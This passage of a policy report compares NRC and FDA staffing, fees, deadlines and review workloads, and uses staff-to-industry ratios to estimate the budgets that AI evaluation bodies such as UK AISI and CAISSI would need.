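The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, directed the NRC to license faster and inspect more efficiently. Six months later the commissioners adopted a new mission statement that adds "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear energy to the old task of protecting the public. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 went further, calling for a rewrite of the agency's rules, caps on fees, and final decisions within 18 months for a new reactor and 12 months for the continued operation of an existing one. The NRC has adopted these deadlines in its own schedules, but it still has to write the rule that would make them fixed.

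Staff began leaving in much larger numbers over the same period.

| Fiscal year | Left | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 198 | 280 |
| 2024 | 211 | 279 |
| 2025 | 335 | 105 |
| 2026, first nine months | 357 | 72 |

The NRC forecast 346 departures and 186 new hires for fiscal 2026. By June, departures had already exceeded the forecast and hiring was far below it. The federal government's deferred resignation programme, which let employees agree to leave at a later date, accounts for only 113 of the departures in these two years. The NRC expects departures to remain higher than usual, largely because private companies pay better. The ADVANCE Act gave the agency special hiring powers, but by April 2026 it had not used them because it was expecting a reorganisation and further efficiencies. It still listed resident inspectors and senior risk engineers among its critical needs.

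So far the NRC has met nearly all of its official deadlines, and its renewal of the Robinson plant's licence was its quickest ever, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing*. But the number of open requests from operating plants to amend their licences rose from 192 at the end of September 2025 to 310 at the end of June 2026. Operators submitted 358 requests in those nine months, and staff completed 244. The shutdown explains part of the shortfall, since staff completed only 41 in the last quarter of 2025, but they also fell behind in both of the following quarters. The on-time figures also make the agency look quicker than it was, because a few reviews that took longer than 12 months counted as on time under the old 24-month schedule.

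Inspection changed most in 2026. In February, the head of the NRC's staff asked the commissioners to approve a shorter baseline inspection programme (King, 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*), and they did so on 25 March (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Together with changes from 2025 and cuts to security inspection, the new programme reduces baseline hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Security inspection hours would fall by about half, Nuclear News reported in *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026).

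The commissioners changed some of the staff's proposals. Staff wanted to send the team that checks how operators fix their own problems only in response to trouble, but the commissioners kept its regular visits, with a smaller team. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes a staff proposal for a combined engineering inspection every year, which the commissioners changed to every three years. Resident inspectors will stay at the plants and use some of the time they save to help with engineering inspections. By 2028, plant operators will run the mock attacks that the NRC now leads, and the NRC will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

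In June the agency also brought its four regional offices, which had supplied most of the inspectors, into a reorganised structure that includes a new office under a chief nuclear reactor inspector.

### Was the NRC too large and too slow?

The industry complains partly about money. An operator pays almost $5.9 million a year per reactor before it requests any work from the NRC, and more than half of each hourly charge covers support and overheads. Delay costs a developer even more, because it has to pay its engineers and investors while it waits. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told lawmakers that data centres and industry urgently need more power and that the test is whether America can build "on schedule and at lower cost", FedScoop reported.

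The NRC justifies less inspection by citing long-term evidence that plants have performed better since 2000, and most are now in the top category. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, adds that inspectors had found few problems using the procedures the NRC dropped. The NRC also argues that with less routine work, inspectors can concentrate on areas such as engineering, emergency preparedness and radiation protection.

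NRC staff made an earlier set of proposals to trim inspections in 2019, which drew criticism, Power Technology reported. The main safety argument against such cuts is that a good record may be a result of inspection, and if so is a poor reason to inspect less. An operator that expects a visit has a reason to fix faults beforehand, so a procedure that finds little may be working as a deterrent. Serious accidents are also so rare that a weaker programme could run for years before anyone saw the effect. In January 2026 the commissioners accepted part of this argument, telling staff to support any reduction with data and ensure that inspectors would still catch a decline in performance as early as possible.

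For fiscal 2027, the NRC expects its leaner oversight of reactors and smaller facilities to save 40 full-time-equivalent positions and $9.1 million, which is less than 1% of its budget and about $95,000 per power reactor. Inspection has never accounted for most of the NRC's spending. Operators will also save some staff time, but the savings are modest given the safety stakes. The case for faster licensing is stronger because a licensing delay can hold up an entire project. But faster licensing also requires experienced reviewers, and the NRC has been losing staff while its queue grows.

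The number of findings can't settle the argument about inspection. It fell from 489 in 2024 to 299 in 2025, which could mean that plants improved or that inspectors checked less because of a shutdown and fewer staff. In April 2026 the NRC also changed its test for whether to record a minor problem, so later totals won't be comparable with earlier ones.

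## How the Food and Drug Administration is staffed and paid for

The FDA's human drugs programme had $2.498 billion and 6,929 full-time-equivalent staff for fiscal 2026, the latest year with a full budget from Congress. Companies paid 73% of that money through user fees. These figures come from the FDA's budget request for fiscal 2027. The programme accounts for about 36% of the agency's spending, and most of the rest goes on food, medical devices, tobacco and biological products such as vaccines.

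Much of the programme's work concerns whether a new product may go on sale. That is closer to evaluating an AI model before release than the NRC's oversight of already licensed plants is.

### Where the money and staff are

| Fiscal year | Human drugs budget | Share from user fees | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2,284 million | 67% | 6,953 |
| 2024 | $2,338 million | 69% | 7,542 |
| 2025 | $2,429 million | 70% | 8,057 |
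| 2026 (enacted) | $2,498 million | 73% | 6,929 |
| 2027 (requested) | $2,537 million | 75% | 6,952 |

In fiscal 2026 the budget grew by 3% while the number of staff fell by 14%, so the budget alone is a poor measure of the programme's capacity. For fiscal 2027 the administration wants taxpayers to contribute $53 million less and companies $92 million more. The programme's full cost is somewhat higher than the table shows because the agency pays for its headquarters and most of its rent from other budget lines, whereas the NRC's $971.5 million includes such overheads.

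Separate laws set the fees for different kinds of drugs. The largest sums come from makers of new prescription drugs and of generics, which are copies of older drugs.

| Source of money, fiscal 2026 | Amount | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | $684.8 million | 2,002 |
| Fees on new prescription drugs | $1,132.6 million | 2,854 |
| Fees on generic drugs | $624.7 million | 1,984 |
| Other fees | $55.8 million | 89 |
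| Total | $2,498.0 million | 6,929 |

Most of these people work at the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, which reviews applications. The FDA's *Operating Plan for FY 2026* gives the centre 5,813 FTE, field inspection 1,063 and the field laboratories 53. Industry fees pay for 80% of the centre's staff but only 28% of the inspection staff, and taxpayers pay for the rest.

The review of new prescription drugs spans more than one programme in this budget. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*, the agency spent $1.759 billion and used 5,153 FTE on this work in fiscal 2025, or about $341,000 per FTE. Fees covered 77% of the spending. These totals include vaccines and gene therapies, which a different centre reviews, and leave out generics. They overlap heavily with the human drugs programme, so adding the two would count many people twice.

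### One application, from trial to decision

The company that wants to sell a drug, called the sponsor, produces almost all the evidence. It designs, runs and pays for the laboratory studies and the trials on patients. FDA staff review the sponsor's plans before human trials begin, can put a trial on hold, and meet the sponsor as the work proceeds. They have deadlines for this too. For example, staff should respond within 30 days when a sponsor answers the FDA's objections to a trial it has halted.

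After the trials, the sponsor submits an application with data on the drug's chemistry, manufacture, pharmacology and effects on patients. FDA staff have 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the review period starts when those 60 days end. The FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within six. A drug normally gets priority if it treats a serious condition and would be a significant improvement. Including the first 60 days, sponsors wait about 12 months for a standard review and eight months for a priority review.

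Physicians then judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, statisticians examine the trial results, pharmacologists study what the drug does in the body, and chemists assess how the company makes it. Inspectors visit factories and some of the places that ran the trials. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 breaks down the staff who work on new prescription drugs by office:

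| Office | Main work | FTE, 2024 | FTE, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Drugs | Medical review and the overall decision | 1,334 | 1,313 |
| Translational Sciences | Statistics and clinical pharmacology | 581 | 597 |
| Pharmaceutical Quality | Chemistry and manufacturing | 460 | 443 |
| Surveillance and Epidemiology | Safety, especially after approval | 266 | 268 |
| Pharmaceutical Quality Operations | Factory inspection | 155 | 128 |

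The FDA either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" that lists what is wrong. A sponsor that fixes the problems can resubmit, and the FDA then aims to decide within two or six months, depending on how much is new. According to preliminary figures, the FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard applications from fiscal 2024 in the first round. It approved Insmed's lung drug Brinsupri, a priority case, 8.0 months after submission, at its target date.

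Sponsors filed 129 original applications in fiscal 2024 and 157 in fiscal 2025. About half were for new active ingredients or biological products, and the rest were mostly for new forms or combinations of known ingredients. Judging by first-round approval rates, about 90 of the 2024 applications were approved in the first round, with more to come from resubmissions. Fewer drugs are new in the stricter sense. The drug centre approved 50 of them in calendar 2024.

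An application for a new active ingredient or biological product takes FDA staff 7,849 hours on average, and any other new application takes 2,922. The agency counts 2,080 hours as one FTE, so the larger figure equals 3.8 people working for a year. The actual team is bigger because specialists divide their time among several applications. The 7,849 hours are little more than a quarter of the 28,000 to 29,000 that the NRC's projected cost implied for the Clinch River construction permit.

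At these averages, reviewing the 157 original applications from fiscal 2025 would take about 828,000 hours, or 398 FTE. That is only 8% of the 5,153 FTE in the prescription drug accounts. The other staff review trial plans, advise sponsors, write guidance, monitor safety and provide support. They also handle changes to drugs already on sale, which in fiscal 2025 included 3,454 requests to change how a drug is made and 280 to add new uses or similar claims. As with NRC inspections, a budget that counted only the core task would miss most of the cost.

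The FDA also publishes what a review costs, though part of the figure is an assumption. In the FDA's *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the agency put the cost of 76 reviews in fiscal 2024 at $290.4 million, or $3.8 million each on average. It had never tracked priority reviews separately. It assumed that a priority review costs 1.67 times as much as a standard one, because it squeezes ten months' work into six (10 ÷ 6 = 1.67). There were 42 priority and 34 standard reviews, so if *a* is the cost of a standard review:

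(42 × 1.67*a*) + 34*a* = $290.4 million

This gives $2.79 million for a standard review and $4.66 million for a priority one. Neither figure includes the earlier work on trial plans. The agency uses the difference to set the extra fee a company pays when it uses certain vouchers to get a priority review. The fee was $1.96 million in fiscal 2026. Congress created these vouchers to reward work on neglected diseases, and companies can sell them to each other.

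These costs are low because the FDA mostly checks evidence that others have produced. Staff may reanalyse a sponsor's data, but they don't repeat its trials, which would cost far more than the review. The programme's 53 FTE in field laboratories make up less than 1% of its staff. The agency does more of its own research once a drug is on sale, through Sentinel, a network of health records. It completed 55 Sentinel analyses in fiscal 2025, against a target of 65. An AI classifier could work as cheaply only if developers had to supply evidence of similar quality.

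### The 1992 bargain

Before 1992 the FDA had a backlog of overdue applications and too few people to clear it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) says reviews then took more than 29 months on average. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), under which companies would pay for more reviewers and the FDA, in return, would commit to measurable goals for review speed. Slides from the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* describe clearing the backlog as a purpose of the first fees.

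The act lasts five years at a time. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, describes this as a compromise that is long enough to plan hiring and computer systems but short enough to revise the goals as science and workloads change. Congress has renewed the act six times, and the current version is PDUFA VII.

The original plan was to hire about 600 more people to review drugs, and the programme has grown far beyond that. Fees brought in a total of $329 million from 1993 to 1997 and $5.26 billion from 2018 to 2022, before adjusting for inflation. The current agreement calls for another 352 posts between 2023 and 2027.

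Approval now takes a median of 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones, according to the Chamber. It compares these medians with an average from 1992. A few very slow cases can raise an average without moving a median, but the improvement is too large for that to explain. The Chamber also credits the act with changing where drugs are first approved. In 1992, 70% of new medicines were approved abroad before they reached American patients, whereas about 70% are now approved first in the United States. Faster review must have helped, but high American drug prices also give companies a reason to apply in the United States first.

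The law sets a total revenue target, which was $1.479 billion for fiscal 2025 after adjustments for inflation, workload and reserves. Application fees should supply 20% of it and annual fees on approved products 80%. The fee for an application that needs clinical data is $4,600,753 in fiscal 2027, down 1.7% from the year before, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The fee is half as much for an application that doesn't need clinical data. Lachman Consultants (2026) suggested that staff cuts or a recovery in the number of applications subject to a fee might explain the decrease.

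The FDA waives the application fee for a small company's first application and exempts many drugs for rare diseases. In fiscal 2025 these and other exceptions covered 43% of applications, counted in full-fee equivalents. Income from application fees also varies, and in fiscal 2024 it fell 25% short of its target. Annual fees make total fee income steadier, as they do at the NRC. In fiscal 2025 companies paid roughly $404,000 for each of about 2,800 products.

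Congress attached conditions to stop fees from simply replacing taxes. The FDA may collect and spend them only if:

- its general appropriation is at least as large as in fiscal 1997, after an adjustment for inflation
- that year's appropriation law specifies how much it may collect in fees
- it spends at least as much taxpayers' money on drug review as it did in fiscal 1997, again after adjustment.

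The FDA spent $148 million of taxpayers' money on drug review in fiscal 1997, which made the minimum for fiscal 2025 $287.6 million. It spent $399.0 million that year. The rule therefore prevents a collapse in public funding but lets the public share shrink as the programme grows. ITIF (2025), a technology policy institute, warned that deep budget cuts could breach the conditions and force the agency to return fees. The FDA's request for fiscal 2027 includes $41.6 million across the agency to stay above such minimums, while cutting other public spending on drugs.

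The FDA can also carry unspent fees into later years. At the end of fiscal 2025, it had enough available to fund about 11.5 weeks of work. This reserve can keep reviews going if Congress fails to pass a budget. A similar reserve would help any fee-funded body with deadlines.

### Fees, deadlines and drug safety

Critics argue that an agency that depends on companies for its budget will come to serve them. Company fees now make up almost 51% of the FDA's total budget, a record, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. The firm noted that this is somewhat at odds with the administration's earlier stance against industry influence.

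The companies also help to write the goals, which FDA officials negotiate with industry before each renewal (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*). Patient and consumer groups have separate meetings and a chance to comment. At one such meeting in April 2026, officials presented the proposed new agreement, and consumer advocates raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA 2026, meeting minutes). The negotiations with industry were over by 20 May (FDA 2026, minutes).

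The fee structure weakens the simplest version of the charge. A sponsor pays when it applies, whatever the FDA decides, and the agency pools the fees, so the reviewers on a case do not depend on that company's payment. More approvals mean more products subject to the annual fee, but the law fixes the revenue target first and then divides it among the payers, so an extra approval mostly lowers everyone's fee later. A rejection issued by the deadline also counts as an on-time decision, and the FDA turns down or delays between a quarter and a third of applications in the first round.

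Deadlines are a more serious concern, because a reviewer who is short of time may find it easier to approve a drug than to justify not approving it. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, New England Journal of Medicine, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs that it approved at other times. The first group had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a later "black box" warning, the most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimates were very uncertain, with a range for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that their own figures showed no such link. The researchers corrected the data and maintained that the pattern held.

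Downing and colleagues found a similar pattern in a later study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), which followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a black box warning or a formal safety notice. Drugs approved close to a deadline had such events at 1.9 times the rate of others. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than the rest, which is hard to explain if speed itself is the danger.

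Difficult cases may account for some of this. Reviewers can approve an excellent drug quickly, but they argue over one with uncertain risks until the last week, so late approvals would turn out worse even if nobody rushed. Neither study can fully separate this effect from deadline pressure.

Delay harms patients as well. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster access under the act had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs that later proved unsafe had cost no more than 56,000. The estimated benefit depends on how much good the new drugs did and how much of the faster review the act caused, but the gap is wide enough that fairly large errors would not reverse the result. On this evidence the act did more good than harm. The evidence on deadlines is still troubling enough that a regulator should be able to extend one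 when a case is unclear. The FDA can already add three months when a sponsor submits a major amendment.

The FDA may face political pressure as well as pressure from industry. In 2025 its commissioner, a political appointee, granted vouchers that let companies get decisions on 18 products within months. The companies had agreed to make drugs more affordable, manufacture in the United States or meet an unmet health need. The vouchers partly reward things that have no bearing on whether a drug is safe.

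### The cuts of 2025

In March 2025 the FDA's parent department announced that the agency would lose about 3,500 jobs. It promised to spare drug reviewers and inspectors.

The promise held better for reviewers. The offices for medical review, statistics, chemistry and safety together had 2,621 full-time equivalent staff (FTE) working on new prescription drugs in fiscal 2025, less than 1% below the year before. Factory inspection staffing fell from 155 to 128 FTE, or 18%. An office that handles executive and administrative programmes also lost a fifth of its FTE.

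The fiscal 2026 budget shows a much larger reduction. The human drugs programme has 1,128 fewer FTE than in 2025, and fees had paid for 885 of those. Fee income for the programme still rose by $109 million. Cutting these posts saved taxpayers little, because the FDA can't spend the fees on anything else. The agency ended fiscal 2025 with $414 million in unspent prescription drug fees, up from $297 million, although it could not legally spend $79 million of this.

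Of the 352 posts promised under the current agreement, the FDA filled 100 in fiscal 2024 but only 24 in fiscal 2025, bringing the total to 275 by the end of September 2025. Fees had given the agency money for reviewers, but hiring slowed because the government wanted fewer of them.

The FDA has shown little sign so far of missing deadlines. It met all ten of its review goals for applications from fiscal 2024, some of which it decided after the cuts. At the end of September 2025 it was meeting eight of the ten goals for fiscal 2025, and it had missed the other two, both for small categories, because of one late decision in each. The fiscal 2025 count is early, because staff had decided only four of that year's 30 standard applications for new active ingredients and biological products. Most of the others fell due in fiscal 2026, when the programme had far fewer people.

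The FDA does worse on procedural goals, such as scheduling meetings and answering sponsors' questions. It met 25 of 32 for fiscal 2024 and was meeting 24 of 31 for fiscal 2025. It was missing about a fifth of them in both years, so the cuts can't be the main cause.

### The agreement due in 2027

The FDA's power to collect prescription drug fees runs out on 30 September 2027 unless Congress passes a new law to extend it. The agency held its first public meeting on the renewal in July 2025, according to its *PDUFA VIII* page. It published the proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 in August 2026, held another public meeting on 16 September and took comments until 16 October. According to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, officials then review the comments, revise the text if necessary and send it to Congress by 15 January 2027.

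Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, called the new deal the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than earlier ones, with less hiring. It would let the FDA extend a target date once at its own discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). That would relieve some of the pressure that worries critics of deadlines, but would also make it easier for an understaffed agency to take longer without missing a goal.

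The Chamber supports an independent assessment of first-round reviews. It also welcomes two new meetings about factories, one before a company applies and one after an inspection, because manufacturing problems are a leading cause of rejection even when trial results are strong. At the September meeting, FDA officials tied the proposal to the administration's priorities, as RAPS's *Graham* reported.

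If Congress missed the deadline, the FDA would lose much of the money that pays its reviewers. The biotechnology industry's trade group, BIO (2026), says that in past cycles the agency prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers as the date approached. The five-year limit lets Congress correct the goals, but it also gives the FDA a strong reason to reach terms the companies will support.

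## Which staff-to-industry ratios are fair

UK AISI has about as many technical staff for each AI developer as the NRC has for each nuclear site. But its budget is about 0.14% of what OpenAI alone spends in a year, while the FDA's budget for reviewing new drugs is nearly 2% of what the drug industry spends on research. Both comparisons are correct, but they give opposite impressions because the first divides by the number of developers or sites and the second divides by spending. Anyone who quotes a ratio should explain why its denominator suits the question.

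| Ratio | UK AISI | CAISSI | NRC, operating reactors | FDA, new prescription drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff per developer, site or product | 17 per developer | 4 per developer | 17 per site | 1 per product |
| Staff-years per decision | 8 per model tested | 2 per model tested | 20 per construction permit | 33 per new application |
| Budget as a share of industry money | 0.14% of OpenAI's spending | 0.02% of OpenAI's spending | 1.7% of electricity sales | 1.8% of drug research |
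| Public staff per 100 industry staff | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 2.0 (all human drugs) |

These figures use UK AISI's planned £60 million (about $80 million) and leave out the £120 million announced in October, which has no yearly breakdown. Several of the industry totals are round assumptions, so small differences between the ratios mean little.

### Staff per developer, site or product

Six is a reasonable count of frontier developers for late 2026. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that six companies signed the White House accord in September. The list is partly political. It includes Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips, but no Chinese developers, even though the budget request for CAISSI includes money to evaluate Chinese models. A strict count might include only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while a broad count that included Chinese and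 European companies could reach 12.

CAISSI's technical headcount has to be estimated from the 30 or so people its budget can pay for. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assumes six to ten technical employees for each support employee at such a body. At a ratio of six to one, CAISSI would have about 26 technical staff.

| Developers counted | UK AISI (100 technical staff) | CAISSI (about 26) |
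|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 each | 9 each |
| 6 | 17 each | 4 each |
| 12 | 8 each | 2 each |

For the NRC, the closest match to technical staff is the people who work on oversight, licensing and research for operating reactors:

(485 + 325 + 99) ÷ 55 sites = 16.5 per site

These 909 people also cover 29 smaller facilities, but that barely affects the result, since the NRC asked for only 30 FTE for those facilities in fiscal 2027. The result depends more on whether the staff are divided by sites, reactors or companies. Dividing by the 95 reactors gives 9.6 people per reactor. Some companies own several sites, and if 25 companies ran all 55 sites, the NRC would have 36 technical staff per company, twice UK AISI's figure.

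The FDA's ratio is much lower. The five main offices that review new prescription drugs and inspect factories had 2,749 FTE in fiscal 2025, and companies paid annual fees on about 2,800 products:

2,749 ÷ 2,800 = 1.0 per product

Most of those products have been on sale for years and need little attention. If each of the 30 or so models UK AISI has tested needed one person, CAISSI would already have almost enough staff. That is hard to believe, because the office has struggled to keep a director.

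Staff per developer is a good test of whether a public body can keep people who know each company's models, safeguards and managers well, but it is little help in judging whether they have enough time for the work. The AI Security Institute lists seven examples of research areas, from cyber misuse to societal resilience. If 100 people were spread evenly over six developers and seven areas, each combination would have about 2.4 people. That's enough to follow a subject, but one resignation would remove about 40% of the staff assigned to it.

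### Staff per decision

UK AISI tests about 12 models a year with 100 technical staff, or 8.3 staff-years per model. This overstates the effort per test because many of those people do research. CAISSI no longer publishes its reports on particular systems, but if it also tested 12 models a year, it would have 2.2 staff-years for each.

The regulators' figures depend almost entirely on what counts as a decision:

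| Regulator and decision | Calculation | Staff-years per decision |
|---|---|---|
| NRC: request from an operating plant | 325 licensing staff ÷ 325 requests a year | 1.0 |
| NRC: renewal of a reactor's licence | 43 ÷ 11 | 3.9 |
| NRC: construction permit at Clinch River | 28,000 to 29,000 hours ÷ 1,481 | 19 to 20 |
| FDA: any application, including changes to existing drugs | 5,153 ÷ 3,891 | 1.3 |
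| FDA: new active ingredient, review hours only | 7,849 hours ÷ 2,080 | 3.8 |
| FDA: new application, including generics | 8,057 ÷ 757 | 11 |
| FDA: new application, excluding generics | 5,153 ÷ 157 | 33 |
| FDA: new application approved | 5,153 ÷ 143 | 36 |
| FDA: novel product approved | 5,153 ÷ 58 | 89 |

The NRC's figure of 325 requests a year is scaled up from the 244 that staff completed in nine months, and it matches the number of licensing staff only by coincidence. The renewal figure uses the budget for fiscal 2027, when the NRC expects to have 11 applications under review. The other NRC figures cover fiscal 2026, except the one for Clinch River, which covers the whole review.

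For drugs, the FDA counted 157 new applications filed and 143 approved in fiscal 2025. Some of the approvals were for applications from earlier years, and neither number includes rejections. The FDA separately counted 58 novel products across its drug and biologics centres in calendar 2025. It also received 600 new applications for generic drugs in fiscal 2025, 140 fewer than the year before, according to Lachman Consultants' *Full FY 2025 OGD Statistical Report Issues* (2025). The row that includes generics counts staff across the whole human drugs programme, because they handle both new and generic drugs.

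The FDA's figures therefore range from 1.3 to 89 staff-years per decision, and people could use them to argue for or against a larger AI body. The lowest figures are poor guides because a new frontier model has more in common with a new drug or reactor than with a change of drug supplier. The highest is also misleading because it attributes all the FDA's work on trials, factories and older drugs to 58 products.

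This ratio suits a body with deadlines. It can show whether staff will keep up with a given number of models, as long as the numerator counts only the people who do that work or the denominator counts everything those people do.

### Budget against industry money

OpenAI's accounts show how easy it is to choose the wrong figure for a staff-to-industry ratio. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) puts the company's 2025 spending at $34 billion and its revenue at $13 billion, a gap of $21 billion. But *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports a loss of around $38.5 billion, based on the audited documents. The loss must include large items outside ordinary spending, so it is a poor measure of how much AI development there is to oversee.

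For 2026 the best available figure is cash burn, the amount by which cash going out exceeds cash coming in. OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). To burn that much, the company must spend its revenue as well. If revenue only equals the $13 billion of 2025, spending comes to about $58 billion:

- UK AISI: $80 million ÷ $58 billion = 0.14%
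- CAISSI: $10 million ÷ $58 billion = 0.017%

Both percentages overstate the evaluators' resources relative to the industry's, because the denominator includes only OpenAI's spending, while the evaluators cover six developers. If the other five together spent as much on frontier AI as OpenAI does, the percentages would halve.

Cash burn alone would be a poor denominator for the industry. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion, which would make its cash burn negative. It attributes an $80 billion "loss" to the rising value of the company's own stock, which forced it to revalue some notes. It also puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, but these run over more than one year, so they can't be compared directly with CAISSI's yearly $10 million.

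The nuclear comparison needs to use revenue instead, because reactor operators don't develop new products the way AI developers do. American reactors generate about 780 million megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed average price of $45 per megawatt-hour, they earn about $35 billion. The NRC's budget line for operating reactors is $411.6 million. Adding its share of corporate support brings the total to about $609 million, or 1.7% of that revenue.

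If the drug industry spends $100 billion a year on research, a reasonable round figure, the FDA's $1.759 billion for reviewing new prescription drugs is 1.8% of that. Even the FDA's whole human drugs programme, at $2.498 billion, would be only about 0.6% of American drug sales, assuming sales of $450 billion.

UK AISI's budget is also about 0.6% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so it matches the FDA's share when measured against revenue but is only about a thirteenth of it when measured against spending. Switching from spending to revenue raises UK AISI's ratio because OpenAI spent far more in 2025 than it earned from customers, and lowers the FDA's because established drug companies earn far more than they spend on research. The switch would lower UK AISI's ratio too if the developer earned more than it spent.

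Comparing a public evaluator's budget with developers' spending helps show what fees developers could afford. They could easily pay for a much larger public body, since $100 million a year would be less than 0.2% of OpenAI's 2026 spending. The ratio is a weak guide to how much money the body needs, because if chip prices doubled, developers might spend far more without giving evaluators any more models to test.

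### Public staff against industry staff

The total payrolls of the six developers are the wrong comparison, because most employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia do not build frontier models. A count of those who do would be uncertain even with full access to company records, since the same engineer may work on a model one month and an advertising product the next. It is more useful to see how the ratio changes with the assumption:

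| Technical staff on frontier models, all six developers | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Under the middle assumption, UK AISI has one technical employee for every 100 in the industry. American nuclear sites employ very roughly 650 people each, or about 36,000 in all, and the NRC has 1,380 FTE for operating reactors, a ratio of 3.8%. The FDA's human drugs programme has 6,929 FTE, about 2% of an assumed 350,000 people in American drug manufacturing. The nuclear and drug ratios count all staff, including guards and office workers, while the AI ratio counts only technical staff. Comparing them is fair only if technical staff make up about the same share of each regulator as of the industry it regulates.

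This ratio suits questions about expertise. If a developer can assign 20 specialists to a dispute over one test result and the public body has only two people who understand it, the developer will often win even if it is wrong. The ratio also indicates how hard hiring will be. UK AISI, for example, could double its staff by recruiting 1% of the industry's technical people. But a public body doesn't need to grow at the same rate as the companies, because ten times as many engineers at OpenAI may still produce only one model for the institute to test.

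### The budgets each ratio implies

Applying a regulator's ratios to the AI industry gives the staff and budget an AI body would need to match that regulator. The table assumes six developers, 12 decisions a year and 10,000 industry technical staff. Its product row uses the 30 models that UK AISI has tested.

| Ratio to match | Staff, NRC ratio | Budget, NRC ratio | Staff, FDA ratio | Budget, FDA ratio |
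|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per developer (NRC site) or model (FDA product) | 190 | $66 million | 55 | $19 million |
| Per decision | 230 reviewers | $112 million | 390 | $134 million |
| Share of industry money | 650 | $230 million | 3,000 | $1.0 billion |
| Share of industry staff | 380 | $130 million | 200 | $70 million |

For the top row, the NRC has 1,747 FTE for its operating reactors, including support staff. That is 31.8 per site, or about 190 for six developers. At $11.1 million per site, six developers would cost $66 million. The FDA spends about $628,000 and uses 1.8 FTE per product, which comes to $19 million and 55 people for 30 models.

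For decisions, the NRC column shows the figures for the Clinch River review multiplied by 12. The review's projected cost of $9.35 million includes overheads, but the count of 230 reviewers excludes support staff. The FDA column shows $11.2 million and 33 FTE per new application, also multiplied by 12.

The industry money row counts only OpenAI. It applies the NRC's 1.7% to OpenAI's $13 billion of revenue and the FDA's 1.8% to OpenAI's $58 billion of spending. Adding the other five developers would increase both budgets, perhaps a great deal. The staff numbers in that row are based on the assumption that total spending per employee is about the same as at the matching regulator, roughly $340,000 to $350,000 a year. The bottom row also uses $350,000, which is also the Institute for Progress's estimate of the full cost of a technical employee at CAISSI.

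The implied budgets run from $19 million to $1.0 billion, a 50-fold range. All of them exceed CAISSI's current $10 million, so CAISSI is small by the standards of older regulators whichever denominator in the table is used. Whether UK AISI is small depends on the denominator. Its $80 million exceeds three of the eight budgets, and with the October money it would probably have $121 million to $134 million, about as much as the FDA's ratio per decision implies.

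Proposals for the American centre fall in the lower part of this range. The Institute for Progress estimates that a limited version would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set the centre up. These sums come from lists of tasks for the centre, a better basis for a budget than another agency's ratio.

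### The $850 million claim

The Institute for Progress also says that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its centre if it devoted the same fraction of the government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. It does not show the calculation, and the result looks too high. In round figures, British public spending is about £1.35 trillion a year and US federal spending about $7 trillion:

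£66 million ÷ £1.35 trillion = 0.0049%

0.0049% × $7 trillion = about $340 million

That is 40% of the published figure of $850 million. A quicker check is to compare total government spending. British public spending is about $1.8 trillion, and the US federal government spends almost four times as much. The matching American budget should therefore be almost four times UK AISI's £66 million (about $88 million). A budget of $850 million would be almost ten times UK AISI's.

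British public spending includes local councils, while the US federal total leaves out what states and cities spend from their own funds. Including that spending might bring the American total to $10.5 trillion and the matching budget to about $510 million. This comparison is fairer, but the matching budget is still well below $850 million.

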